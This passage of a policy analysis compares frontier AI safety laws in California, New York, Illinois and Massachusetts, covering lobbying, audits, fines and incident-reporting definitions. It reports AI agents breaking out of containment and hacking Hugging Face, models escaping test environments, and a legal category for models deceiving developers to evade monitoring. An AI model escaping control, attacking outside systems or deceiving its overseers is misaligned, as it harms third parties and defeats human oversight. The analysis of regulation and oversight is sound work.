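| Published report on each new model | Yes | Yes |
| False statements about compliance | Illegal | Illegal |
| Security for the model's weights | Not included | Framework must describe it |
| Incident reports to the state | Not included | Within 15 days |
| Whistleblowers | Existing laws protect staff who report a false statement | Separate protection for some staff |
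| Independent audit | Not included | Not included |

(Weights are the numbers that a model learns in training, and anyone who steals them has the model.)

Anthropic's proposal and SB 53 share a core, and SB 53 adds to it. The proposal and Wiener's amendments came only two days apart, so neither can have been a simple response to the other, although each side may have known what the other was preparing. Both drew on practices that Anthropic and its rivals had already adopted. The evidence therefore supports the claim that companies supplied much of the law's content, but not that a company drafted the bill.

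### The audit duty and the whistleblower clause

The July 9 announcement did not mention audits. Legislators added an audit requirement, to take effect at a later date, later that month and removed it in early September. The act now requires large developers only to disclose the extent to which outside evaluators were involved in assessing a model's catastrophic risks, and a developer that used none can comply by reporting that.

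Industry opposition probably explains the removal of the audits. CSIS sees it as a sign that such clauses are fragile when companies object, and *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that tech lobbying weakened the law. But no published request links the deletion to a particular company, as Anthropic's letter links Anthropic to changes in SB 1047. Wiener also had to satisfy a governor who had vetoed his last bill, and might have given up the audits without any company asking.

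Late amendments also narrowed the whistleblower clause, according to Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*. The July version protected "employees and contractors" who revealed evidence of critical risk or of violations. The enacted version covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. SB 53's own protection therefore wouldn't cover an engineer who works on a chatbot's speed and happens to see that colleagues have falsified a safety test, or a contractor who ran the test. California's general whistleblower law would still protect the engineer if she reported what she reasonably believed was a violation.

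Another abandoned clause addressed Newsom's original objection. If the attorney general found that smaller developers might create catastrophic risks, he would have had to send the legislature a proposal for managing those risks. The act would not have covered those developers unless the legislature passed a new law.

### Where the developers stood

Anthropic endorsed SB 53 on September 8, 2025, days after legislators removed the bill's audit requirement. The timing is consistent with the requirement having been an obstacle, though Anthropic didn't cite its removal as a reason for the endorsement.

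Accounts of OpenAI's position on SB 53 conflict. TechCrunch reported that OpenAI and Meta lobbied against the bill and that an OpenAI letter had discouraged Newsom from signing it. The letter, which OpenAI published in August 2025, did not mention SB 53. In it, OpenAI asked California to treat a developer as complying with state rules if it had signed the EU's Code of Practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency. That would have made most of SB 53 unnecessary for OpenAI even if the bill passed. The letter can fairly be called an attempt to weaken or displace the bill, but OpenAI did not formally oppose SB 53 as it had opposed SB 1047.

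| | SB 1047 | SB 53 before Newsom signed it | SB 53 afterward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Asked for amendments, then gave cautious support | Endorsed it | Supported it |
| OpenAI | Opposed it | Asked for EU or federal compliance to count instead | Welcomed it as a path to matching federal rules |
| Meta | Opposed it | Lobbied against it, according to TechCrunch | Called it a positive step |

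All three companies viewed the milder bill more favorably, and the two that had resisted it welcomed it once it became law. By August 2026, OpenAI was asking California to strengthen the act. A company's general position on regulation is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which bill text it was responding to and when.

Newsom signed SB 53 on September 29, 2025, exactly a year after his veto. He described it as a blueprint for other states, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*, and New York was the first to use it.

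### New York's act before and after December 2025

New York's legislature had passed the RAISE Act, sponsored by Assembly member Alex Bores and Senator Andrew Gounardes, that June, three months before SB 53 became law. That version required developers to have safeguards against unreasonable risks of critical harm and barred them from deploying a model that posed such a risk, according to Willkie's *New York State Senate passes RAISE Act to establish reporting requirements* (2025). Developers also had to keep records of their safety tests detailed enough for outsiders to repeat them, and let the attorney general see their full safety plans, according to Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*.

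Governor Kathy Hochul could have signed or vetoed the bill as it stood. New York also allows chapter amendments, in which the governor signs a bill after legislative leaders promise to pass her changes in the next session. These promises are not legally binding, but no legislature has broken one. Hochul has used chapter amendments more than any earlier governor, on about one bill in seven, according to MultiState's *New York's AI Safety Bill Faces Uncertain Fate* (2025).

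She signed the RAISE Act on those terms in December 2025, and signed the promised changes on March 27, 2026. The changes are in New York State Senate's *An act to amend the general business law, in relation to transparency* (2026), which repeals the original article and puts a new one in its place. The result can be compared with both of its parents:

| | RAISE Act as passed, June 2025 | California's SB 53 | RAISE Act as amended, 2026 |
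|---|---|---|---|
| Developers with the main duties | More than $100 million spent on computing for training | More than $500 million in revenue | More than $500 million in revenue |
| Releasing a model with an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Banned | Not banned | Not banned |
| Deadline for most incident reports | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Independent audit | None | None | None |
| Whistleblower section | None | Yes | None |
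| Registration and fees | None | None | Both |
| Highest fine | $10 million, then $30 million for later violations | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

New York's RAISE Act, as it now stands, does not require audits. A large developer must describe how it uses third parties to assess risks, and disclose how far they were involved with each new model. Lawyers and journalists have described the act's audit rules differently. Kilpatrick's *From Transparency to Oversight* said that companies must audit their safety plans, and eWeek's *AI Accountability Takes Center Stage as New York Approves RAISE Act* reported that the June bill required third-party audits.

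New York legislators appear to have dropped the audits and the employee protections themselves, six months before Hochul's deal. New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act*, the original bill from March 2025, had a section on employees' rights and referred to an "audit report". The version the Senate passed in June had no employee section, and the passage that had mentioned an audit report covered only the safety plan. Hochul is responsible for the loss of the ban on releasing dangerous models and for the smaller fines.

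### Traces of California's text

Besides the matching definition of catastrophic risk, a wrong cross-reference in New York's amended act is evidence of copying. California requires large developers to send the state regular summaries of the risks from using their own models internally, and puts this duty in its transparency section. New York's drafters moved the duty to their reporting section, but a later clause exempting the summaries from public-records requests still refers to them as if they came under the transparency section. The error is hard to explain unless the drafters began with California's text and failed to update one reference when they rearranged it.

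The other slip is that New York's law uses California's term for a crime. One kind of catastrophe it covers involves a model doing something that would be a crime if a human did it, such as "theft, including theft by false pretense", which New York's penal law calls larceny.

Hochul asked for the rewrite. In her signing memorandum, she objected that the bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", as quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The objection has some merit, since the June text banned "unreasonable" risks without defining how much risk was unreasonable. News reports also described heavy lobbying by technology companies before she acted. The AI Alliance, an industry group, had argued in June that developers can't foresee every harmful use of a model and might stop offering advanced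 models in New York, according to IAPP's *NY sends AI frontier model bill to the governor’s desk*. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, had worried about multimillion-dollar fines for technical violations. Anthropic and OpenAI both expressed support after she signed.

New York certainly copied from California, and its governor's role is documented. The companies probably influenced her, but the size of their effect has not been measured. SB 53 made her request much easier to grant because it gave her a finished alternative that the industry had accepted and another Democratic governor had signed.

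### What New York kept and added

New York kept the 72-hour deadline, which starts when a developer determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe one has. If people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to alert the appropriate authority, as in California.

Under a new registration requirement, a large developer that operates a frontier model in New York must file a disclosure statement naming its major owners and renew it every two years. Developers also fund the office that supervises them, and the state sets each developer's share. An unregistered developer faces a penalty of $1,000 a day, which is trivial for a company of this size, but it also owes the unpaid fees.

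The office's power to write rules may matter more than the deadline. It may consider additional reporting and publication requirements where they would make models safer or companies more open. New York's rulemaking power is narrower than the one California's DMV used to revise its driverless-car rules, because it covers information and doesn't mention permits or restrictions on a model. Starting in 2028, the office must also publish a yearly report that recommends any changes the act needs.

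The act takes effect on January 1, 2027. In September 2026 Hochul appointed Marc Gilman to lead work on it. Gilman was the first full-time employee of the new Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust, according to WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines* (2026). Hochul also said she would look for ways to build on the act.

### Money against the sponsor

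After the vote, some of the industry's political spending focused on Bores. Leading the Future, a political committee whose donors include Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments. That November it named Bores, who was running for Congress in Manhattan, as its first target. By February 2026 it had spent more than $1 million on advertisements against him. That month Anthropic gave $20 million to a rival organization, Public First Action, which spent $450,000 supporting Bores. Meta set up its own political committees for state races.

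This money cannot have affected the legislature's vote in June 2025. The November announcement could have affected Hochul, who was still deciding what to do with the bill, but she had her own reasons for caution, and no document links the announcement to her decision. The spending may have more effect on legislators elsewhere, who can see the political consequences they might face for sponsoring such a bill.

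The Bores campaign is poor evidence of what voters think about AI laws. The advertisements against him were mainly about his past work at Palantir, a data company with immigration-enforcement contracts, and contained little about the RAISE Act. The donors on each side also disagreed with companies in their own industry, so the result could not be a win or loss for a single AI industry position.

### The comparison of nine frameworks

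CSIS compared six state bills (SB 1047, SB 53, the RAISE Act, Illinois's SB 315, and bills in Michigan and Massachusetts) with the safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice, the Seoul commitments and Anthropic's proposal. All nine texts called on companies to write a safety framework, publish at least part of it, assess a model's risks, and take steps to reduce them. The texts differed more on which companies, models and harms to cover.

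CSIS found that the heaviest regulatory approaches had failed, while "more modest approaches that mirror industrial practice have become law." It also saw a possible "lock-in effect", since the New York and Massachusetts bills quickly became more like SB 53 after it was finalized.

The pattern is real, but the sample is small. Of the six bills, only SB 1047 had definitely failed by June 2026, when the analysis ended, and the Michigan and Massachusetts bills were still pending. The rest of the evidence comes from stricter clauses, such as New York's ban on releasing dangerous models, that were removed before their bills passed. Illinois is an exception because its act requires the audits that California and New York removed from their bills.

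SB 1047 failed even though California's legislature passed it. New York's legislature likewise passed a stronger version of the RAISE Act, and in both states the governor then insisted on a milder law. Resistance to strong frontier AI laws has come mostly from governors' offices, where the record of who asked for what is thinnest.

New York's changes are weak evidence of lock-in in the strict sense, because Hochul chose the common text before SB 53 took effect, when departing from it was still easy. A stronger test is whether either state can depart from the text now that companies have built their compliance work around it.

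### Did companies write their own standard?

Critics of these laws can argue that companies regulated themselves and got legislators to enact the result. The California Assembly's analysis of SB 53 supports this argument, since it says the bill sets no particular standards and "simply requires developers to explain whether and how" they manage catastrophic risks. A state that turns industry practice into law also adopts the faults in that practice. CSIS cites a review by the nonprofit SaferAI that rated every company's risk management weak or very weak, with the best scoring 34 percent.

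Supporters answer that promises are more useful when they can be enforced. AEI argues that mandatory transparency is the right first step for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. New York's legislators made a similar case in the act itself, finding that the major developers already published safety frameworks but that not all of them gave the public consistent or sufficient information.

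Suppose a large developer's safety framework promises that, before the release of each new model, outside experts will test whether it could help someone make biological weapons. The developer then skips the tests because a rival is about to launch. Before 2026, it might have suffered bad publicity for breaking its promise. Under SB 53, skipping the tests is illegal, and the attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million. Publicly claiming to have done the tests would be a separate violation.

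Suppose the developer changes its framework before the launch to make outside testing optional. It must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The justification may embarrass the developer, but the change is legal because the law does not require outside testing.

The law makes voluntary promises enforceable but lets companies decide what to promise. Which of these matters more depends on whether developers keep their frameworks demanding when competition gives them a reason not to, and the law relies mostly on public pressure for that. A $1 million fine is at most 0.2 percent of the annual revenue of any developer large enough to have these duties.

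In April 2026, Anthropic chose not to release its Mythos model to the public because of its ability to find software flaws. CSIS points out that no authority could have compelled that decision, and that another company might have decided differently. The June version of the RAISE Act would have given New York a basis for objecting to the release of such a model.

### SB 53's first year

Disclosure was poor before SB 53 took effect. CalMatters (2025) reported that a Stanford group tracking AI openness found that only three of 13 companies regularly reported incidents, and that companies' average transparency score had fallen over the previous year. SB 53 gave companies a legal duty to disclose. In December 2025, for example, Anthropic published a framework specifically to comply with it.

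Checking what companies publish is harder. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues that the act has no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement would rely on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. In an early example from February 2026, a watchdog group called the Midas Project accused OpenAI of releasing a coding model without safeguards that its own framework required. OpenAI replied that the framework required them only for models that could also act independently for long periods. The two sides disagreed over an ambiguous sentence that OpenAI had written, and no auditor was responsible for deciding what it meant.

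The act's most obvious gap appeared when OpenAI's agents broke out of containment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. State officials concluded that the incident fell below SB 53's reporting threshold, as Pho reported in September 2026. The definition of a "critical safety incident" makes this less surprising than it sounds. It has four parts:

- someone gains access to a model's weights or alters or steals them, and the result is death or injury
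- a catastrophic risk comes about and causes harm
- a developer loses control of a model, causing death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to escape controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk

A hack that injures nobody does not meet the first or third part of the definition, which both require death or injury. It meets the second only if the harm comes from a risk on the scale of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. Otherwise, only the fourth part could apply, and it requires both deception and a higher risk of catastrophe, so a model's escape alone would not qualify.

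Wiener told Pho that Newsom should have signed the original bill, SB 1047. That bill probably would have come closer to covering the hack, because its definition of an incident included a model acting on its own or a serious failure of a developer's controls, even if no one was injured. But the incident also had to increase the risk of critical harm, and OpenAI could have argued that the hack did not.

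New York also copied California's definition of a critical safety incident, before anyone had noticed the gap in it. New York's 72-hour reporting deadline is shorter, but it wouldn't apply to a similar hack, because the hack wouldn't count as a critical safety incident. New York's office may be able to close the gap by using its power to add reporting requirements.

Ziosi and colleagues review SB 53 at length in *Trust but Verify* (Carnegie Endowment, November 2026). They describe the act as a way to produce evidence for later laws and credit it with inspiring those in New York and Illinois. They conclude that California needs to ensure the government receives enough information about serious incidents and to strengthen the outside evaluation of models. They expect the state's early choices, such as how detailed a framework must be, to shape its policy for years.

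The review's contributors have inside knowledge of the subject, which strengthens the review but is also a reason to read it with care. Cuéllar, who helped lead the expert group that proposed "trust but verify", co-wrote the review and has since joined Anthropic. Another author now works at the California emergency office that receives incident reports, and an adviser to the project has moved to OpenAI. Their finding that the approach needs better verification carries more weight than their praise, because people with these ties might be expected to defend it.

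Newsom had reached a similar view by then. That September he ordered state agencies to study stronger measures, including mandatory independent checks and emergency shutdowns, according to Moses's *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (2026). The recommendations came out on November 18, after what the governor's office called dozens of recent incidents in which models had escaped test environments and exploited weaknesses on outside platforms. The state would set baseline standards and require independent testing during training, development and deployment, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). The recommendations go further than SB 1047, which would have required developers to be able to shut down their models, by also letting the state order them to do so.

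## Illinois in 2026: a liability shield and mandatory audits

Illinois adopted the independent audits that legislators in California and New York had dropped from their own bills. Governor JB Pritzker signed the law, SB 315, on July 6, 2026, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). OpenAI endorsed the bill in May, a month after supporting a different Illinois bill, which would have protected developers from lawsuits over catastrophes.

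### The three bills

State Senator Bill Cunningham introduced SB 3444, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (Illinois General Assembly, 2026), in February. The bill would have shielded a developer from liability for "critical harms" unless it caused them intentionally or recklessly. A critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in property damage. The harm had to come from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or from a model doing something that would be a crime if a human did it.

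To qualify for the shield, a developer had to publish a safety protocol, follow it before releasing the model, and publish a transparency report at release. The protocol needed only a "high-level summary" of topics such as testing and safeguards. A developer could skip both documents if it did not expect the new model to differ materially from one it had already evaluated. A developer could also qualify by complying with a similar law in another state, so one already complying with California's SB 53 could probably have claimed the shield without doing anything new.

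SB 3261, which Senator Mary Edly-Allen had filed a day earlier, took the opposite approach. Its House companion, HB 4705, has the same summary and the same title, the *Artificial Intelligence Public Safety and Child Protection Transparency Act*. HB 4705 would have banned large developers from using or releasing a model that posed an unreasonable catastrophic risk. It would also have required yearly audits and made companies with popular chatbots publish plans for protecting children.

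*Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground* (Munis, 2026) reports that SB 3261 would have made developers liable if a model injured a child or caused severe emotional distress. The milder House text would have required chatbot companies to report deaths and injuries and let the attorney general fine them for breaking the bill's rules, but it gave families no new right to compensation.

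Edly-Allen announced SB 315 in May. It uses the California and New York text and keeps the audits from SB 3261, but leaves out the child-safety rules and the ban on dangerous models.

| | SB 3444 | SB 3261, from its House companion | SB 315 as enacted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety documents | A condition of the shield | Required | Required |
| Releasing a model with unreasonable catastrophic risk | Not banned | Banned | Not banned |
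| Independent audit | None | Yearly | Yearly |
| Deadline for most incident reports | None | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Negligence suits over a catastrophe | Blocked if the developer qualifies | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Highest fine | None | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

### One disaster, with and without the shield

Suppose a developer's published protocol promises to test whether a new model could help someone make a biological weapon. The developer runs the tests, and a tester reports that rephrased questions sometimes get past the safeguards. A manager wrongly decides that the flaw is minor and releases the model on schedule. Terrorists then use the model to help them make and release a pathogen that kills 150 people.

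In an ordinary negligence suit, the victims' families would have to prove that the developer owed them a duty of care, that it was less careful than a reasonable developer would have been, and that its carelessness caused the deaths. One well-known test of carelessness, which Judge Learned Hand set out in 1947, asks whether

B < P × L

where B is the cost of a precaution, P is the probability of the harm it would prevent, and L is the size of the loss. If fixing the flaw would have cost $1 million and removed a 1-in-1,000 chance of an attack causing a $1.5 billion loss, then P × L is $1.5 million. The fix was worth its cost, so the developer was careless to skip it.

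The families could still lose. The developer would argue that the terrorists' crime caused the deaths, and the families would answer that the developer had foreseen exactly this misuse, because it had tested for it.

Under SB 3444, the families would probably lose even if they proved all of this. The attack killed more than 100 people with a biological weapon, and the developer had followed its protocol, so the shield would apply once the developer published the transparency report. To overcome the shield, the families would need to prove recklessness, which generally means knowing about a serious risk and consciously ignoring it. An email in which the manager admitted that the flaw was dangerous might be enough, but evidence that he had misunderstood the warning would not.

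The threshold also means that the developer could have owed more after a smaller disaster. If the pathogen had killed 90 people, injured nobody else and done little property damage, the shield would not have applied and the families could have sued for negligence.

Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, told Munis that companies engaged in highly dangerous activities are typically liable regardless of their state of mind. By that standard, even the negligence rule is lenient. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, called the bill's approach "pretty indefensible" because it gave near-total protection in exchange for very weak requirements.

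A supporter of the shield could answer that the threat of ruinous lawsuits over other people's crimes might keep useful models off the market. That is a better reason to limit damages or require insurance than to leave victims with nothing when the developer was careless.

SB 315 leaves existing legal remedies alone. The families could sue for negligence, though they couldn't sue over a violation of the act itself.

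### Who wrote the bills

The public record lists the sponsors of the three bills but not their drafters. SB 3444 shows the strongest sign of company influence. A developer with its own safety protocol could qualify for the shield by agreeing to the EU's Code of Practice requirements or by signing a testing agreement with a federal agency. In an August 2025 letter to Governor Newsom, OpenAI had asked California to accept the same two alternatives. The bill therefore probably draws on OpenAI's ideas, but the match doesn't prove that the company supplied the text, so SB 3444 can't be called company-drafted.

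SB 315 seems to combine the audits in SB 3261 with the structure of another of Edly-Allen's February bills, *SB3312* (Illinois General Assembly, 2026). *It's just a bill* (Miller, 2026) quotes the news site Transformer, which traces SB 315 to SB 3261. But SB 3312 had the same title as SB 315, used California's term "frontier AI framework", and sent incident reports to the same state emergency agency.

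Much of the wording in Illinois's SB 315 came from other states. The final text, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, includes the phrase "theft, including theft by false pretense", which New York had also copied from California. The registration rules resemble New York's and carry the same $1,000 daily penalty.

Companies helped to amend the bill. According to Capitol News Illinois, a nonprofit news service, later changes addressed concerns from Anthropic, Senate Republicans, the state emergency agency and Secure AI, a nonprofit that supports AI regulation. The changes clarified auditors' qualifications, what an audit should include and how to protect company secrets. The available accounts don't link each change to the group that asked for it. Ann O'Leary, OpenAI's vice president of global policy, wrote in the Daily Herald's *Illinois is showing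 the nation how to govern AI* that the company had engaged with policymakers "as the bill took shape", and she thanked the lawmakers for drafting it.

### OpenAI withdraws its support for the shield

In April, an OpenAI spokesperson defended SB 3444's approach as a way to reduce serious risks while getting the technology to people and businesses. Anthropic opposed the bill and supported SB 3261. Its head of state and local government relations, Cesar Fernandez, said a transparency law should not be a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability." Charlie Bullock of the legal research group LawAI called SB 3444 a contender for "worst state AI bill of all time."

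OpenAI changed its position in mid-May. Caitlin Niedermeyer of OpenAI told the Illinois Senate in written testimony, "We do not support the liability safe harbor included in SB 3444." She wrote that the company had backed the bill because it would help align state rules with emerging national standards, and that some people had mistaken its silence about the shield for support.

This explanation is hard to reconcile with the bill. SB 3444 made publishing safety documents a condition for getting the shield, not a separate duty. Without the shield, the bill would have required almost nothing. The routes through EU and federal rules, which may have been what OpenAI mostly cared about, were also ways to qualify for protection from lawsuits.

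SB 3444 never got a committee vote. The Senate extended the bill's deadline several times and then sent it back to the Assignments Committee on May 22, according to the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026).

By then OpenAI and Anthropic had both endorsed SB 315. *Bill Regulating Powerful AI Models Advances* (Schweikert, 2026) reports testimony from Scott Wisor of Secure AI that three leading developers had found in their own safety evaluations that their models could meaningfully help someone build a biological weapon. The Senate passed the bill 52–5 and the House 110–0.

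Three technology trade groups opposed the bill: NetChoice, the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) and the Chamber of Progress. Their defeat suggests that trade groups have less influence when two of the companies facing the heaviest duties disagree with them. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* partly attributes the bill's success to OpenAI's change of position. But Edly-Allen had proposed audits in February, long before OpenAI supported them, and the bill passed the House unanimously, so it might have succeeded without the company's endorsement.

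### What the auditor checks

Large frontier developers, defined by the same computing and revenue thresholds as in California and New York, must hire an independent auditor every year. This duty begins on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after a company first qualifies, whichever is later.

The auditor checks whether the company has complied with Section 10 of the act. That section requires the company to publish and follow a safety framework, publish a report on each new model, summarize for the state the risks from using its models internally, and avoid materially false statements about safety. The audit does not cover the rules on incident reports, whistleblowers and registration, which are in other sections, although Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) describes it as covering the whole act.

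The auditor does not have to test a model or decide whether it is safe enough to release. If a company promised certain tests, the auditor must check that the company ran them, but does not have to decide whether they were the right tests. The EU's Code of Practice, by contrast, generally requires outside experts to evaluate the model.

The auditor's report must include:

- whether the company substantially complied, with an explanation of any material deviations and recommendations for improvement
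- a detailed assessment of internal controls, including whether senior staff have the power to carry out the rules
- the auditor's methods, the kinds of information reviewed, the personnel involved and any conflicts of interest
- the lead auditor's signature

The company has 30 days after receiving the report to publish a summary and a redacted copy. It must also send the redacted copy to the emergency agency and the attorney general. It can remove trade secrets and information that could endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but must explain the redactions as far as those concerns permit. Officials who ask for the report are entitled only to a version with these redactions, whereas HB 4705 would have let the attorney general inspect the unredacted report.

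A company that doesn't get an audit faces a fine of up to $1 million, or up to $3 million for a later violation. The attorney general could use a critical audit as evidence that the company broke its own framework, a violation that carries the same fines. But a critical audit brings no automatic penalty and can't stop a release.

If a developer promised outside tests for biological risks and then skipped them to beat a rival, an audit would reveal the violation, unless the developer had first amended its framework to make the tests optional.

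Vague promises are another problem. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, gives the example of a framework promising that "we may also solicit external expert input", which an auditor can't meaningfully check. HB 4705 would have required auditors to list every passage too unclear for them to judge compliance, but SB 315 doesn't. Such a list would have been useful in the dispute between OpenAI and the Midas Project, which depended on how an ambiguous sentence in OpenAI's framework was read.

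### Auditing without a profession

The trade groups argued that the audits were premature because there were no certified auditors, established methods or agreed safety standards. Senate Republican leader John Curran said that nothing in an early draft would stop his next-door neighbor from being an auditor. Amendments then required auditors to have "demonstrated competence", including experience working with technical experts in frontier model safety. Ninia Linero of TechNet still objected that private auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards or certifications.

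Latham & Watkins also expects a shortage of qualified auditors, because financial auditors may know too little about AI safety, while safety researchers may lack audit experience or independence from the developers. The act requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards", but doesn't identify any for frontier AI or direct a state agency to write them.

The NYU center called the objection weak because developers and auditors have until 2028 to prepare, and a legal requirement gives people a reason to train auditors and develop methods. Without one, few companies would pay for audits, so the profession might never form. The center also pointed out that checking a company against its own framework is much easier than judging a model's safety, on which experts still disagree.

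The reply is convincing for specific promises. An auditor can usually determine from records and interviews whether a company ran a test before releasing a model. The reply is less convincing for a promise to apply "appropriate" safeguards, because the auditor must decide what was appropriate. The center suggested that the emergency agency issue nonbinding guidance on what makes an audit adequate.

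More time won't make auditors independent of the companies they check, because each developer chooses and pays its auditor and can hire a more lenient one the next year. The act does bar auditors and developers from having a financial interest in each other or using payments that depend on the results.

The act's audits and fines don't apply to companies below the $500 million threshold, though Jeremy Kudon of the American Innovators Network, a coalition of startups and small AI companies, called the audits an "expensive requirement" for startups. His stronger argument was that industry growth could push many more companies over the threshold. HB 4705 would have let the attorney general update the definition, but under SB 315 only the legislature can change the figure.

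### What the three states share

Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the three states' laws a common template that has effectively become a national standard. Their definitions of catastrophic risk are virtually identical, as are their thresholds for computing power and revenue. All three require a safety framework from large developers and a report on each new model, and leave enforcement to the attorney general. None creates a private right of action. The main differences are these:

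| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main duties begin | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2028 for frameworks and audits |
| Independent audit | None | None | Yearly |
| Deadline for most incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Whistleblower section | Yes | None | Yes |
| Registration | None | Every two years | Every year |
| Highest fine | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
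| Local AI safety rules | Blocked | Not addressed | Blocked |

The laws also let developers meet some state duties by complying with an equivalent federal standard, according to Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026). Illinois added the condition that the federal standard require audits at least as rigorous as its own. A federal standard without audits wouldn't qualify, though Congress could still preempt the state law.

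Illinois strengthened the template by adding audits, but adopting the template weakened what Edly-Allen had first proposed. HB 4705 would have required a report whenever someone stole a model's weights, even if nobody was hurt, and whenever a loss of control materially increased catastrophic risk, even without injury or deception. SB 315 instead uses California's narrower definition of a critical safety incident, under which OpenAI's hack of Hugging Face went unreported. HB 4705's broader definition might have covered it, although OpenAI could have disputed that the hack raised the risk of catastrophe.

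There is no record of why the sponsors made this change. They may have wanted matching text or needed votes. Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab called SB 315 an incremental step that lawmakers thought they could achieve, and worried that such modest standards could "get locked in as the long-term norm."

### Two lobbying strategies

OpenAI calls its strategy "reverse federalism". Chris Lehane, its chief global affairs officer, told Politico in May that with Congress deadlocked, he wanted several big states to "mirror each other" and so create a national standard in practice. He said the plan had already succeeded in California and New York.

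Lehane's account gives OpenAI too much credit for California's law. OpenAI had sought a way around SB 53 in its letter to Newsom, and it welcomed the act only after he signed it. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Wants to Rewrite Its Washington Playbook With ‘Reverse Federalism’ Strategy* similarly credited the company with shaping the laws in both states. The evidence better supports the view that OpenAI first resisted the California law, then embraced it as a template and promoted it elsewhere.

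After Pritzker signed SB 315, *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* (Lehane, 2026) listed the elements that states should share: safety frameworks with published risk assessments, incident reports and independent audits. Only Illinois requires audits, so AEI's list of what the three laws have in common doesn't include them. OpenAI had therefore added Illinois's new duty to its own version of the template. Kudon had appealed to uniformity to argue against the audits, complaining that they broke the principle of three states "all following the same framework."

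Lehane warned states against going much further, saying extra provisions risked "policy creep." He wrote that states shouldn't manage significant national security risks or conduct highly technical reviews. A ban like the one in HB 4705 could require both, since the attorney general would have to show that a model posed an unreasonable risk of helping with, say, a biological weapon.

OpenAI would be able to use one compliance program in several large states, and would have some protection against stricter laws elsewhere. Lehane also expected matching state laws to make a federal standard easier to pass. If Congress adopted the template, OpenAI would already comply with most of it.

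Anthropic's choices in Illinois fit a different strategy, in which each new state adds duties to the last state's law. It backed SB 3261, which would have gone well beyond the California and New York laws, and then SB 315, with its mandatory audits. Anthropic could gain commercially from this. If its safety practices are as good as it says, audits would let it prove this to customers and would expose rivals that break their promises. It could also afford the extra costs more easily than a smaller competitor. But a company that sincerely feared catastrophic risks would back the same bills, so we can't tell from its choices which motive mattered more.

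OpenAI's support for the audits is harder to explain as an attempt to block stronger regulation, because the company endorsed the stronger bill while SB 3444 was still pending. Public criticism of SB 3444 may have made it too embarrassing to keep supporting. The audits also burden companies less than they might seem to, since each company writes the framework that its auditor will use.

Both companies could support SB 315 because it kept the common text and added only one major duty. If another state proposed HB 4705's ban on dangerous models, they would have to choose between keeping state laws consistent and supporting stronger ones. Anthropic has supported the Senate companion to that ban, while Lehane's warning about technical reviews suggests that OpenAI would resist it.

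## Massachusetts and California: attempts to go beyond the shared requirements

OpenAI and Anthropic, which had previously supported the same legislation, disagreed over a bill in Massachusetts. In July 2026, the state Senate voted to require large developers to hire outside experts at least once every 120 days to assess how dangerous their models are. Anthropic supported the requirement, while OpenAI and Google opposed it. A month later, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had once tried to avoid. These proposals test whether other states can add to the text that California, New York and Illinois share, or whether that text has become the limit.

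### Massachusetts copies California twice

Senator Barry Finegold's first bill was much stricter than the shared text. S. 37, the Massachusetts Legislature's *An Act promoting economic development with emerging artificial intelligence models and safety* (2025), covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and $100 million of computing to train. It would have required developers to be able to shut a model down and to hire an outside investigator every year, and it would have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Most of this came from California's SB 1047, which Newsom had vetoed less than four months before Finegold filed his bill.

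Nine days after Newsom signed SB 53, a replacement for Finegold's text was on file in Massachusetts. The replacement, S. 2630, kept his title, but *Five AI trends in the 2026 US state legislative session* (Botero and Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) describes it as reproducing California's law. The text looks like a hurried copy. It refers to "subdivisions", as California statutes do, where S. 37 had "subsections". California's planned public computing cluster, CalCompute, became "MassCompute". The rules on reporting incidents, which have their own section in California's law, begin in the middle of Section 2 with the lettering restarted at (a), apparently because someone dropped a heading.

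The yearly outside check disappeared along with the rest of S. 37. In July 2026, the Senate's budget committee voted 16–0 for an economic development bill that included a revised version of the frontier rules. The committee's text kept California's definition of catastrophic risk almost word for word but widened the definition of a critical safety incident. Theft of a model's weights would count even if nobody was hurt, as would a loss of control that materially increased catastrophic risk. Illinois's HB 4705 had contained similar rules, but SB 315 left them out.

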